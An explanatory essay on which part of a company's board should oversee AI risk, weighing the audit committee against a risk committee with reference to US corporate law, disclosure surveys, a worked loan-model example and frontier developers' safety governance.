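# Which Part of a Company's Board Should Oversee AI Risk

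## How boards divide their work, and where AI oversight sits now

A board of directors is the group that shareholders elect to direct a company. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves strategy and the largest transactions, and monitors how the executives run the business. At a large listed US company, most directors are independent, meaning they hold no executive post and have no material tie to the company or its managers. Management, meaning the chief executive and the people below, does the daily work. When a bank installs an AI model to catch fraud, managers choose the supplier, test the model and decide when to switch it off. The directors' job is to make sure that managers do this competently and that the board hears about problems.

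A board has to decide whether all its directors will oversee AI together or a committee of them will do it. An audit committee, made up of independent directors, oversees financial reporting, internal controls and the auditors. A risk committee oversees how the whole company identifies, limits and monitors risk. A technology committee oversees technology strategy, investment and often technology risk. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, may also have an independent safety committee with no executives on it. This committee oversees the safety of the models and may have the power to stop a release.

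### Committees and the law of delegation

US stock exchanges generally require a listed company to have an audit committee, a compensation committee and a nominating and governance committee. The board sets out what each committee must oversee, and what it may decide, in a committee charter. Boards can add other committees, but they more often assign new subjects to existing ones, according to *How board committee responsibilities and structures are changing*, a study by the accounting firm EY of companies in the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Between 2021 and 2024, the share of those companies that mentioned environmental and social matters among the audit committee's duties rose from 6% to 22%. AI became a subject for boards during the same period.

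Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under section 141(a) of the state's General Corporation Law, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do. Section 141(c) lets the board form committees of one or more directors and delegate its powers to them. There are few limits on this for companies formed since July 1996 and older ones that have opted in. A committee cannot change the bylaws, and it cannot approve or recommend to shareholders any step, such as most mergers, on which the statute requires a shareholder vote. Within those limits, a committee could do almost anything a board might want done about AI, such as hiring its own experts, setting conditions for using a model or, if the board's resolution allowed it, blocking a product launch.

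Only directors can sit on such a committee, but companies also call some groups of managers "committees". *Tracking AI Disclosures Across Corporate America* (Chen, 2026) describes four levels of AI governance at Intuit, the financial software company: the board with its audit and risk committee, an "AI governance committee", a responsible-AI team, and the employees. Intuit lists the AI governance committee separately from the board, so it is presumably a management body. If so, it has none of the board's powers under section 141(c).

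Section 141(e) protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers, employees or board committees, or on experts whom the company chose with reasonable care, on matters within their competence. A director outside the audit committee can therefore rely on that committee's report about, say, a security flaw in an AI supplier's product when voting, without repeating the inquiry.

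But section 141(e) gives little protection to a director who never hears from the committee or has reason to think its report is wrong. Every director also still owes the company duties of care and loyalty after the board delegates work to a committee. The Model Business Corporation Act, the template for many other states' statutes, states that creating a committee does not by itself satisfy a director's duties. In practice, the other directors still have to know what the committee covers, hear from it regularly, ask questions when it stops reporting, and return the subject to the full board if it outgrows the committee.

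### Who is accountable, and in what sense

People discussing who is "accountable" for AI tend to confuse three groups: the executive who runs AI, the directors who oversee that executive, and everyone shareholders can sue or vote out.

The executive in charge of AI answers to the chief executive and can lose the job, but at many companies it is hard to say who this person is. For *Artificial intelligence (AI) revisited* (2025), the accounting firm Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance, an association of company secretaries and in-house lawyers, asked which departments had primary responsibility for AI. Of 61 respondents, who could choose several answers, more than half named cross-company working groups, and more than half named the IT department. A working group may have no single head whom a board can question. For *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures*, EY read the filings of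 80 of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, and found that 8% identified a management role that briefs the board on AI, compared with 89% for cybersecurity.

The overseeing directors question the executive rather than manage AI risk themselves, and the choice of committee determines which directors do most of the questioning. That choice affects legal exposure less than people sometimes assume. Shareholders can sue directors who never sat on the relevant committee for failing in bad faith to oversee the company, which is known as an oversight claim. Shareholders also vote on every director by name.

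Naming a committee makes it easier for shareholders to know which directors to vote against. Glass Lewis, which advises institutional investors on how to vote, wrote in its 2025 guidelines that it might recommend voting against the responsible directors where poor oversight of AI had done material harm to shareholders. That threat is weak where a founder controls the votes. Wenger, in *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, an analysis for Glass Lewis, notes that several AI-related shareholder proposals at Meta in 2025 won high support among unaffiliated shareholders, but that the company's dual-class share structure masked this support.

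### The risks that reach a board

The risks fall under five rough headings, and they look different at a company that uses AI and at a frontier developer.

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. False statements by an AI developer's system can also affect people who never dealt with the company. In 2025 a Norwegian man complained to Norway's data protection authority that OpenAI's ChatGPT had falsely described him as the murderer of his own children.

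Security risk often begins with staff. Samsung restricted generative AI tools in 2023 after engineers pasted internal source code into ChatGPT. *Cyber and AI Oversight Disclosures* (Niemann, 2025), a summary of the EY study, cites a survey in which 58% of US employees admitted giving sensitive company information to large language models. Frontier developers also risk having their own designs stolen. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details of the company's technology, and that executives told the board but not the public.

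In a 2023 legal compliance case, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that facial recognition at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had led staff to accuse innocent shoppers of theft. The settlement barred the chain from using the technology for surveillance for five years. For AI developers, the largest legal costs so far have come from disputes over training data. Wenger mentions the copyright litigation over material Meta allegedly used to train its models, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors over pirated books.

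Companies can also mislead people about their AI. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, penalized two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. When AI developers mislead people, it tends to be about what a model can do. Meta drew criticism in 2025 for promoting its Llama 4 model with a leaderboard score from an experimental version that differed from the one it released.

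The last heading is harm from a released model. In 2025 the toymaker FoloToy suspended sales of an AI teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model, after consumer advocates found that it would discuss sex and tell children where to find knives. A model developer's decision has wider effects than FoloToy's withdrawal of one product, because it affects everyone who uses or builds on the model. Wenger's references include the investigation that Britain opened into X in January 2026 over sexualized deepfakes made with Grok, the model of X's sister company xAI.

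PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* asked about 600 directors of US public companies to pick the AI risks that most concerned them. A combined category of security, data privacy and intellectual property came first with 69%, ahead of large investments without clear returns (44%) and overreliance on AI outputs (35%). These are mostly the concerns of companies that use AI, and a frontier developer's board would presumably rank the risks from its released models far higher.

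No existing committee's work matches the whole list. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* gives the audit committee model governance and AI in financial reporting, the compensation committee the effects on the workforce and on incentives, and the nominating and governance committee what the company tells investors about AI. CPAB's *2026 Audit Committee Insights* (2026) reports a similar division by audit committee members who met with CPAB, Canada's audit regulator. They saw financial reporting, internal controls and fraud as candidates for the audit committee, and wider strategic, operational or reputational questions as matters for other committees or the full board.

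### What companies disclose

Companies describe their oversight arrangements in the proxy statement, which shareholders receive before the annual meeting, and most counts of where AI oversight sits are based on these statements. The main counts come from Glass Lewis, EY, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), and ISS's corporate advisory business, ISS-Corporate. ISS, which like Glass Lewis advises on shareholder votes, published its count in *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), and ISS-Corporate published its own in *Artificial Intelligence and Governance*. The headline figures range from 6% to 54%.

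| Source | Companies | Data from | Disclosure counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger | S&P 100 | 2025 | AI oversight by the full board or a committee | 54% |
| EY | 80 of the Fortune 100 | Filings to July 2025 | At least one committee with charge of AI | 40% |
| ISS-Corporate | S&P 500 | 2025 | Board oversight of AI | 22% |
| ISS | 3,048 US companies | January 2026 | Board-level oversight of AI | 8% |
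| ISS-Corporate | Russell 3000 | 2025 | Board oversight of AI | 6% |

Glass Lewis also found that, among the S&P 100 companies that disclosed board oversight of AI, 63% named a committee, most commonly audit or technology, and 37% named the full board. Across the whole index, about 34% named a committee, 20% named the full board and 46% disclosed neither.

EY gives a more detailed breakdown. Of its 80 companies, 21% gave AI to the audit committee and 25% to some other committee, and a few did both. A year earlier, each figure was 8%. At the companies that had named a committee, audit committees received 44% of the assignments, and nominating and governance, technology, compliance, risk and "other" committees received between 8% and 15% each. The audit committee's share of companies is higher than its share of assignments, because some companies named more than one committee. The published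 percentages fit 39 assignments across 32 companies, with 17 assignments going to audit committees, so the audit committee had a role at 17 of the 32 companies, or 53%. It is clearly the most common single choice, but slightly more companies (20) used some other committee.

The audit committee's responsibility for AI can also be loosely defined. EY found that other committees more often had AI written into their charters, and that companies described those committees' work on AI more fully. In a 2024 Glass Lewis survey, 49% of US investors wanted AI oversight written into a charter or similar document.

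Individual companies fit these categories badly. According to Wenger, Lockheed Martin's full board keeps primary oversight, but its audit committee oversees AI in finance, its classified business committee oversees AI in secret programs, and its governance committee is responsible for a goal on ethics training for AI developers. Meta uses a privacy and product compliance committee, and Citigroup uses a technology committee. Chen reports that Visa's board keeps overall oversight and assigns AI risk to a combined audit and risk committee, so a researcher could justify placing Visa in at least three categories.

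### Why the figures differ

Company size explains much of the spread. If 54 of the S&P 100 disclose AI oversight, and 22% of the S&P 500 do (about 110 companies), then only about 56 of the other 400 do, or 14%. The Glass Lewis and ISS-Corporate figures can therefore both be right. The Russell 3000 also includes much smaller companies, where disclosure is even rarer.

Definitions matter as much. ISS's earlier analysis, *Roughly 15 Percent of Large U.S. Companies Disclose Board Oversight of AI*, bases its headline figure on a broad measure, and only 1.6% of the S&P 500 specifically disclosed oversight by the full board or a committee. The year also matters because disclosure has grown so fast. JD Supra's *ISS Identifies Early Trends in 2026 Proxy Season* reports ISS's finding that the share of S&P 500 companies explicitly identifying AI as a matter for board oversight rose from 3.2% in 2023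 to more than 20% in 2025. *Proxy Season Trends & Takeaways* (Morrison, 2025) cites an EY finding that the number of S&P 500 companies naming a committee for AI more than tripled in a single season.

ISS lists financials and health care among the five sectors that account for nearly 75% of all disclosed AI oversight. Yet *Investors push boards toward stronger AI accountability* (Suljanovic, 2026) reports ISS-Corporate's finding that only about 5% of companies in each of these two sectors disclose any, which puts both near the bottom among sectors. These figures can both be true because the two sectors contain many listed companies. The rate within a sector is the more useful figure for a director who wants to know what peers do.

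All of these figures count disclosures, and a board may oversee AI without disclosing it. Deloitte's 2025 survey asked about practice instead, and 60 respondents said where primary oversight of AI lay. The most common answer was that neither the board nor any committee had express responsibility. That was the answer at 16% of companies worth more than $10 billion and 38% of those worth $2 billion to $10 billion. Among the larger companies, oversight most often lay with the audit committee (25%), and among the smaller ones that had assigned it, with the full board (21%). With so few respondents, one or two companies can noticeably change these percentages, and the respondents, as members of a governance association, may well work for better-organized boards than most. Assigning oversight did not guarantee regular discussion, either. At 70% of the larger companies AI came up ad hoc or as needed,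 and at 7% it came up quarterly.

Companies have been much quicker to disclose AI as a risk than to say who oversees it. The Conference Board, a business research group, reported in April 2026 that 83% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. But its researcher Andrew Jones said that many were "still working through who owns oversight".

All the committee counts above come from filings made in 2025 or earlier. The main findings since then concern skill and readiness. The share of S&P 500 companies crediting at least one director with AI experience rose from 11% in 2022 to 37% in the 2026 proxy season, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). But in PwC's September survey, 71% of directors said their boards needed stronger AI skills. The same month, *Audit committees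 focusing on emerging risks like AI* (Cohn, 2026) covered a survey by Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms. Close to 250 audit committee members responded. AI governance ranked among their top three priorities, but 82% described their own oversight of it as emerging or limited, according to Deloitte's *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition*.

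## The case for the audit committee

Supporters of the audit committee point out that nearly every listed company already has one. A board that wants a new committee for AI has to find members, write a charter and arrange for staff to report to it. The audit committee hires and questions the outside auditor, and it hears from internal audit, the staff who check whether the company's controls work. A control is any step that prevents or catches an error, such as having a second person approve a large payment.

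Cassidy, Hittner and Parsons of Deloitte make a broader version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence*. They treat the committee's duties on accounts, auditors and compliance as parts of one larger duty to oversee the processes a company uses to manage every type of risk. On this view, members need to find out whether managers have a sound process and follow it. They don't need to know how a neural network learns, just as they don't need to know how to run a refinery.

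The audit committee also has to deal with AI even if the board assigns AI oversight elsewhere. PwC's *Oversight in the AI era* lists five areas of the committee's work that AI affects: controls over financial reporting, internal audit, external audit, compliance and fraud prevention, and risk management. If an AI tool matches invoices to payments, the committee has to know the tool works before it can trust the accounts. The committee also commonly reviews what the company tells investors, which now includes claims about AI like those for which the SEC charged Delphia and Global Predictions. Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Committees Need To Know About AI Governance* advises members to ask for concrete measures of AI performance and to ask whether anyone independent has reviewed the controls over AI disclosures.

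Cybersecurity is a precedent. *How Should Boards Govern AI and the Next Wave of Technology?* (Henderson, 2026) reports that 75% of S&P 500 companies assign it to the audit committee. The popularity of this arrangement is poor evidence that it works, though. *AI Governance* (Morrison, 2026) summarizes a Conference Board report from June, which found that AI oversight had shifted toward technology committees since 2023, although audit committees kept their lead.

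Most of the advice in favor of the audit committee comes from accounting firms, which audit committees hire, so it should be read with some caution. The firms also publish the objections, however. Henderson, who leads EY's center for board matters in the Americas, raises both main objections.

### What the law requires

The audit committee owes most of its powers to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 301 added section 10A(m) to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, under which exchanges must refuse to list companies that do not meet its audit committee requirements. Each member of the committee must be a director who takes no consulting or advisory fees from the company and is not otherwise affiliated with it. The committee appoints, pays and oversees the outside auditor, and it can hire its own lawyers and advisers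 at the company's expense. It must also have procedures for handling complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing, including anonymous complaints from employees.

The audit committee also gets information through two other sections of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 404 requires managers to assess the controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the outside auditor also gives an opinion on them. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to tell the auditor and the audit committee about significant deficiencies in those controls, and about any fraud by people with an important role in the controls.

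The independence rule matters most at companies where a founder controls the votes. US exchanges exempt such companies from having a majority of independent directors and from having independent compensation and nominating committees, but not from having an independent audit committee. At a founder-controlled technology company, the audit committee may therefore be the only committee that has to be independent. Private companies, including any frontier developer that has not listed its shares, have no such obligation.

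New York Stock Exchange rule 303A.07 also requires a listed company to have an internal audit function. The company's audit committee must help the board oversee that function and the company's compliance with the law. The committee must meet separately with managers, internal auditors and outside auditors. It must also discuss the company's policies on risk assessment and risk management.

The exchange's commentary on that last duty allows a board to give AI to a risk or technology committee, although people sometimes cite the duty as if it settled where AI belongs. Managers assess and manage risk, and the audit committee must discuss the guidelines and policies that govern how they do it, but it need not be the only body responsible. Many companies, especially financial ones, handle risk through other bodies, and their audit committees have to review those processes only in a general manner.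 Even then, the audit committee must still discuss how the company assesses risk overall. Nasdaq, where many technology companies list, requires neither this discussion nor an internal audit function.

EU law is broadly similar. The Statutory Audit Directive generally requires listed companies, banks and insurers to have an audit committee. The committee monitors internal controls, risk management and internal audit, but only as they relate to financial reporting.

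The law therefore requires a listed company to have a well-equipped audit committee, but it does not make that committee responsible for overseeing AI. The complaints procedure has a similar gap. If an engineer believes that a chatbot is harming teenagers, section 10A(m) does not require the company to bring that complaint to the committee, because it is not about accounting. Many companies run a single hotline for all complaints, which solves the problem in practice if someone forwards the relevant ones to the committee.

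### How an AI failure would reach the committee

Suppose a listed consumer lender scores loan applicants with an AI model from an outside supplier. Company policy tells staff to retest the model after every update. In March the supplier sends an update, the staff skip the test, and the new version starts approving too many risky borrowers.

In May an analyst notices that loan approvals have jumped and tells the manager who runs the model. The manager should log the problem, alert the risk and compliance staff, and restore the old version. If the manager does nothing, the analyst can use the whistleblower line. Bad loans affect the loss reserves in the company's accounts, so this complaint falls under the procedures that Sarbanes-Oxley requires.

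Internal audit may also find the fault without a tip. *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (Loupe, 2026) reports that 77% of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their audit plans. The auditors would ask for a list of the model's updates, look for a test record to match each one, and find none for March. They would then run the missing test, estimate how many loans went wrong, grade the finding by severity, and agree with the responsible managers on a date for the repair.

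The head of internal audit takes serious findings to the audit committee, usually at its next quarterly meeting, and can raise them in the private session if managers have been resisting. Meanwhile, the finance staff work out whether the loss reserves are too low. If the missed test amounts to a significant deficiency in financial controls, the chief executive and chief financial officer must also report it to the committee, so the committee does not depend on internal audit alone. Its members can ask who skipped the test and why nobody noticed for two months. They can hire their own expert, have internal audit check the repair, and report to the full board.

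A new committee would not have this machinery on its first day, which is probably the best argument for the audit committee. But the machinery can be slow, because internal auditors work through an annual plan and might not review this model until the following year.

It can also miss problems. If the March update had also made the model reject good applicants from certain neighborhoods, the loss reserves would have shown nothing wrong, because rejected applicants have no loans to default on. The committee would have heard about these rejections only if the auditors had decided to test for unfair refusals or somebody had complained.

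### Whether the committee has time

*Director Essentials*, a guide from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), acknowledges that directors sometimes call the audit committee the "kitchen sink" of the board. KPMG's *2025 Audit Committee Survey Insights* (2025) found that most audit committees carried heavy risk agendas and that some were reconsidering what they should oversee. According to Zavarella and Lee (2025), more than 600 committee members and chairs worldwide answered that survey, including 85 in the United States. Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI* (2026) describes a survey of audit partners in which 57% named AI governance among the biggest challenges for audit committees, compared with 51% for cybersecurity.

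In the September 2026 survey by Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality, 82% of audit committee members called their oversight of AI emerging or limited, and 70% picked technology, including AI, as the skill their committee most needed. AI ranked among their top three priorities, up from seventh of nine in the previous edition, the Center for Audit Quality's *Audit Committee Practices Report*.

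Most of the 237 people who answered that earlier survey, in the fall of 2024, sat on the boards of US public companies worth more than $2 billion. Only 20% said the audit committee had primary oversight of AI, up from 14% a year before, while 58% named the full board and 10% the risk committee. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Oversight in the AI Era* (2025) cites a PwC survey from the same year with almost the same split for emerging technology in general, in which 57% named the full board and 17% the audit committee. If the division in 2026 was at all similar, many of the 82% belonged to committees that did not have the main responsibility for AI, and some of their boards may have intended those committees' oversight to be limited.

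The earlier survey can also be used to estimate how much time AI could get. The average quarterly meeting lasted 2 hours and 28 minutes, or 592 minutes over four meetings. The survey does not break this time down by subject, so the table shows two assumed cases, in which financial reporting, controls and the auditors take either half or two-thirds of it. In both cases, the committee splits the rest equally among its other subjects, including AI.

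| Time left after core work | 3 other subjects | 5 other subjects | 9 other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (296 minutes a year) | 99 minutes a year for AI | 59 | 33 |
| One-third (197 minutes a year) | 66 minutes a year for AI | 39 | 22 |

The survey's ranking has nine priority areas, and few committees would have primary responsibility for all of them. A committee that did, and that spent half its time on core work, would have about eight minutes for AI at each meeting. The Center for Audit Quality suggests that presenters use a third of their slot and leave the rest for discussion, which would give directors between five and six minutes for questions. That is hardly enough time to discuss the lender's missed test, let alone every other AI system the company runs.

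These figures leave out preparation, calls between meetings and extra meetings, so they understate how much time a diligent committee spends. The shortage is also fairly easy to fix. Adding half an hour on AI every quarter would lengthen the average meeting to 2 hours and 58 minutes, only 14 minutes more than the average in the survey a year earlier. And 88% of members agreed that they had enough time to cover their agendas, while 12% disagreed.

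Members may be poor judges of this, however, since a committee that rushes through the accounts may not know what it missed. *Are Audit Committees Overloaded?*, by Ashraf, Choudhary and Jaggi, provides more independent evidence. It examines boards that had the audit committee oversee financial risk management on top of its core work, and finds weaker financial reporting at those companies. The extra duty may not have been the cause, because companies with complicated finances may be more likely both to assign it and to make errors.

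Other studies count the posts that directors hold. Sharma and Iselin (2012) found that, after Sarbanes-Oxley, companies whose audit committee members sat on more boards were more likely to misstate their accounts. Tanyi and Smith (2015) found lower reporting quality where the committee's chair or financial experts held similar posts elsewhere. Directors with too many boards and committees with too many subjects both have less attention to give to the accounts, though their positions are not quite the same. Overall, the research supports the objection, but none of it measures what happens when a board adds AI to the committee's work.

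A board can free up the audit committee's time by moving some subjects to other committees. In Corporate Board Member's *Audit Oversight In 2024*, a director described a board that had given cybersecurity, AI, and environmental and social matters to a risk committee so that the audit committee had time for its core work. The NACD guide describes a more gradual shift, in which the audit committee takes on a new subject first and another committee eventually takes it over. On that account, it is reasonable for the audit committee to oversee AI at first, even if another committee should do so in the long run.

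Brandt, a director who also sits on the board of the property company Macerich, doubted in the same Corporate Board Member article that extra committees would help, because the same people have to staff them. A study summarized in the American Accounting Association's *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance* also gives little support to the idea that a technology committee relieves the audit committee of IT duties. It found that companies with a technology committee were more likely than others to write IT duties into the audit committee's charter. The same was true of companies that had suffered breaches, so the pattern may simply reflect greater concern about IT.

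### Strategy, and harms that never reach the accounts

The other main objection concerns the members' expertise. Henderson warns that audit committees may focus on the risks of technology and neglect its potential benefits to the company. A committee that asks only about controls may never consider whether a rival's use of AI is about to make the company's main product obsolete.

Boards can divide AI oversight among several committees. Henderson describes an insurer that gave technology risk to its audit and risk committee, investments in digital transformation to its finance and investment committee, and technology acquisitions to its corporate development committee. This works if someone brings together what each committee learns. An insurer that replaces its claims staff with an AI system is both making an investment and taking a risk, so the directors who approve the investment for its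 savings should also know the system's error rate.

Harms to outsiders are harder to deal with. Under US accounting rules, a company records a legal loss once the loss is probable and the company can estimate it, which is usually after the damage has happened. Even then, some harms barely appear in the accounts. The settlement over Rite Aid's facial recognition, for example, included no fine.

Defenders reply that the audit committee's work was never limited to the accounts. Rite Aid's case was about legal compliance, which the New York Stock Exchange's rule already includes in the committee's work. KPMG's *On the 2026 audit committee agenda* urges audit committees to keep internal audit focused on critical risks beyond financial reporting and compliance. The committee's methods also apply to AI. Deloitte's *COSO AI framework* explains that COSO, which issued the control framework most large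 US companies use, has published guidance on applying internal controls to generative AI.

This reply is persuasive where the company already has a sound rule and the danger is that staff will ignore it. Internal auditors can check whether anyone tested a chatbot before launch, whether the results met the company's standard and whether the right person approved the chatbot. They are less able to judge whether the standard was strict enough. This limit may not matter much for a retailer with a customer-service chatbot, because the worst errors are fairly easy to imagine and write rules against. It matters a great deal for a frontier developer, whose internal auditors could confirm that staff ran every required safety test on a new model but would need specialist help, such as outside audits, to know whether those tests could detect a dangerous ability.

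## The case for a risk committee

Supporters of a risk committee want directors to decide, before managers deploy an AI model, how strict the company's standard for it should be. Once the model is earning money, managers have reasons to defend it.

They also argue that AI risk rarely stays in one department. Suppose a bank uses one supplier's model to answer customers, flag fraud and sort loan applications. Three managers may each correctly report a small risk of an outage, but a single outage would stop all three services at once. A committee that oversees risk across the company is a natural place to combine those reports.

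Audit committee members are responsible for the accounts, which will come first in a busy quarter. Members of a separate risk committee can give risk the whole meeting. Some companies, including Visa and Intuit, have a committee with "risk" in its name but don't get this benefit, because the same committee also oversees the accounts. Penguin Solutions, an IT company, comes closer with its cybersecurity and technology risk management committee, which Chen reports oversees how the company uses generative AI.

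### Limits, indicators and escalation

The committee's work starts from the company's risk appetite, a written statement of how much risk the company will accept in pursuit of its goals. Henderson advises boards to define one for technology. A statement that the company has "a low appetite for AI errors" is nearly useless, because no result could contradict it. A better statement gives a quantity, such as the most money the company is willing to lose in a year through a model's mistakes.

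Managers then need measurements that show whether the company is staying within its risk appetite. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a method borrowed from older high-risk industries. A key risk indicator measures the danger, for example the share of a model's decisions that are wrong. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for example the share of updates that staff test before use. Each risk threshold is paired with a control threshold. If the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. A company that wants to accept less risk from the same model therefore needs stronger safeguards.

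Escalation rules specify in advance who must hear about a crossed threshold, how soon, and what they must then do. Without them, a manager who sees a bad number can delay reporting it for a month, hoping the next one is better.

A chief risk officer usually runs this system day to day. This person needs direct access to the committee, because if every report went through the chief executive, the directors might never hear that a favorite project had exceeded its limit.

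### An error limit for a credit model

The consumer lender whose staff skipped a test in March could have used such a system. Suppose it approves 5,000 loans a month, or 60,000 a year, and loses an average of $4,000 on each loan that its own lending policy should have ruled out. The board decides to accept at most $12 million a year in losses from these mistakes. At $4,000 each, that allows 3,000 wrong approvals a year, or 5% of all approvals, so 5% becomes the limit.

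Experienced loan officers recheck a random 500 approvals by hand every month, because waiting for borrowers to default would take too long. The model normally gets about 2% wrong, or 10 in 500. The committee also approves a warning level of 3%.

| Wrong approvals in the monthly sample | Who hears | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 15 (under 3%) | The model's manager | Records the result for the quarterly report to the committee |
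| 15 to 24 (3% to under 5%) | The chief risk officer, within one working day | Looks for the cause and orders a second sample |
| 25 or more (5% and over) | The chief risk officer and the committee's chair, the same day | The officer restores the old version, and the committee meets within a week |

A model with a true error rate of 2% would reach 15 errors by chance about once a year, but it would almost never reach 25. A warning at 15 errors therefore leads to an inquiry rather than a shutdown.

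Suppose the March update pushes the true error rate to 8%. The March sample would contain about 40 wrong approvals, and the lender would restore the old version in early April. By then it would have made 300 more bad loans than usual, at a cost of $1.2 million. If the fault had continued until the end of May, it would have cost $3.6 million.

A control indicator could have worked even faster. Company policy requires a test after every update, so the threshold is 100% and a single untested update would breach it. But the chief risk officer's staff would need their own access to the update log, because the people who skipped the test are unlikely to report it.

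The lender can also recheck refusals, but small samples make unfair treatment hard to detect. If 500 refusals a month come evenly from ten groups of neighborhoods, each group has 50, and a 2% error rate means one wrong refusal per group. That is too few to distinguish unfair treatment from chance, so the lender would need much larger samples or several months of data. A company also can't announce that it accepts a certain amount of illegal discrimination, so for harms like this, staff can use a threshold to decide when to investigate but not to define an acceptable level.

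### The rule for large banks

The model for this is the risk committee that US law requires at large banks. Congress created the requirement after the financial crisis, in section 165 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the Federal Reserve applies it through Regulation YY. According to a footnote in a Fed proposal in the Federal Register (2026), Congress later raised section 165's general threshold from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, but let the Fed apply its standards from $100 billion. The risk committee requirement still starts at $50 billion, under a separate rule in eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards (Regulation YY)* for bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, with between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

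For companies above $100 billion, eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* requires a risk committee that approves the company's risk-management policies worldwide and oversees how managers carry them out. This must be the committee's "sole and exclusive function", so a bank could not meet the rule with a combined audit and risk committee. The committee must report directly to the board, meet at least quarterly and keep full records, including of its risk decisions.

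The chair must be an independent director who has not worked for the company in the past three years and has no close relative who was an executive officer there during that time. At least one member must have experience managing the risks of large, complex financial firms. The rule sets no such requirements for the other members, and none of them has to know anything about AI.

The bank must also appoint a chief risk officer with similar experience, who oversees the setting of company-wide risk limits and checks that the bank keeps to them. The officer reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive, and must tell the committee about new risks and weaknesses in risk management. The officer's pay must not discourage an objective view of the bank's risks.

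Even at a bank, the risk committee shares decisions with the full board and senior managers. At least once a year, the full board approves the acceptable level of liquidity risk, the danger of running short of cash, and at least twice a year it checks that the bank is within that level. The risk committee approves the emergency funding plan. Senior managers set the detailed limits and must consider, before launching a new product, whether its risk fits the level the board approved. A board could divide AI oversight in the same way, with all the directors deciding how much risk to accept and the committee tracking the indicators.

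British guidance is looser. The FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct, says firms "should consider" a board risk committee to advise the board, which stays responsible for risk. The rule's existence does not show how much such committees have made banks safer.

### What researchers proposed and what AI developers did

AI governance researchers were recommending a similar committee for AI developers by 2023. That spring, for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI developers, universities and civil society to rate 50 proposed practices, and 51 responded. One optional item said that developers should have a permanent board committee to oversee their risk management. Of the 37 people who answered it, 30 (81%) agreed, 20 of them strongly. Two strongly disagreed, one was neutral and four did not know.

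That is strong support, though slightly below the average of 85% across all 50 practices. But respondents were agreeing with a general idea, and the researchers suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement throughout the survey. Respondents also didn't have to choose between a risk committee and an alternative, such as an audit committee with the same duties. At the time, the leading developers appeared to have neither a board risk committee nor a chief risk officer.

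Developers have since only partly adopted this approach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety policies of 12 developers and found board-level oversight of risk in three. OpenAI's board can reverse executives' decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from them. Naver, a South Korean internet company, leaves final decisions to its board or the board's risk management committee. Anthropic's board approved the company's safety policy and received reports on its models, but had no designated risk committee.

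Only Anthropic described an executive resembling a chief risk officer in detail. This "Responsible Scaling Officer" approves decisions to train or release models and also oversees the safety policy, so Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the job was to make decisions or to challenge them. Under Amazon's escalation rule, a team that finds that a model exceeds a critical threshold reports to the senior vice president in charge of developing it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers, but not to the board.

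The study graded companies against the Campos framework, and most of the researchers behind both worked at SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit. A low grade therefore partly measures how far a company is from one group's proposal. The grades also cover only what companies have published, and a board may do more than its company's policy says.

The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted under Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and other experts, calls for developers of the most capable models to assign oversight of their gravest risks. They can assign it to a specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. The code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*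 (2025).

### Companies without a bank's risk staff

Critics object that few companies outside finance have a separate risk committee, and that boards rarely give one the main responsibility for AI. Supporters can reply that banks have these committees because the law requires them, so their rarity elsewhere is weak evidence about whether they would be useful.

The more serious difficulty is practical, because a risk committee needs specialist staff. A bank's risk committee relies on a chief risk officer and on staff whose job is to measure risk. If a furniture maker formed the committee without hiring such people, its directors would be reading reports from the managers whose projects they were supposed to limit. Hiring them might make sense for an insurer that lets AI settle claims, but probably not for a company that uses it mainly to draft emails.

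A company can also use the method without a risk committee. The British government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* tells boards to receive formal reports at least quarterly, choose measurements, and agree a tolerance for each one based on the company's appetite for cyber risk. This is good advice for AI too, and an audit committee or a full board could follow it. A separate committee mostly adds time, but even that is uncertain. A bank's risk committee also has to cover bad loans, interest rates and cash, so it may spend no more time on AI than an audit committee would.

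### Risks that are hard to measure

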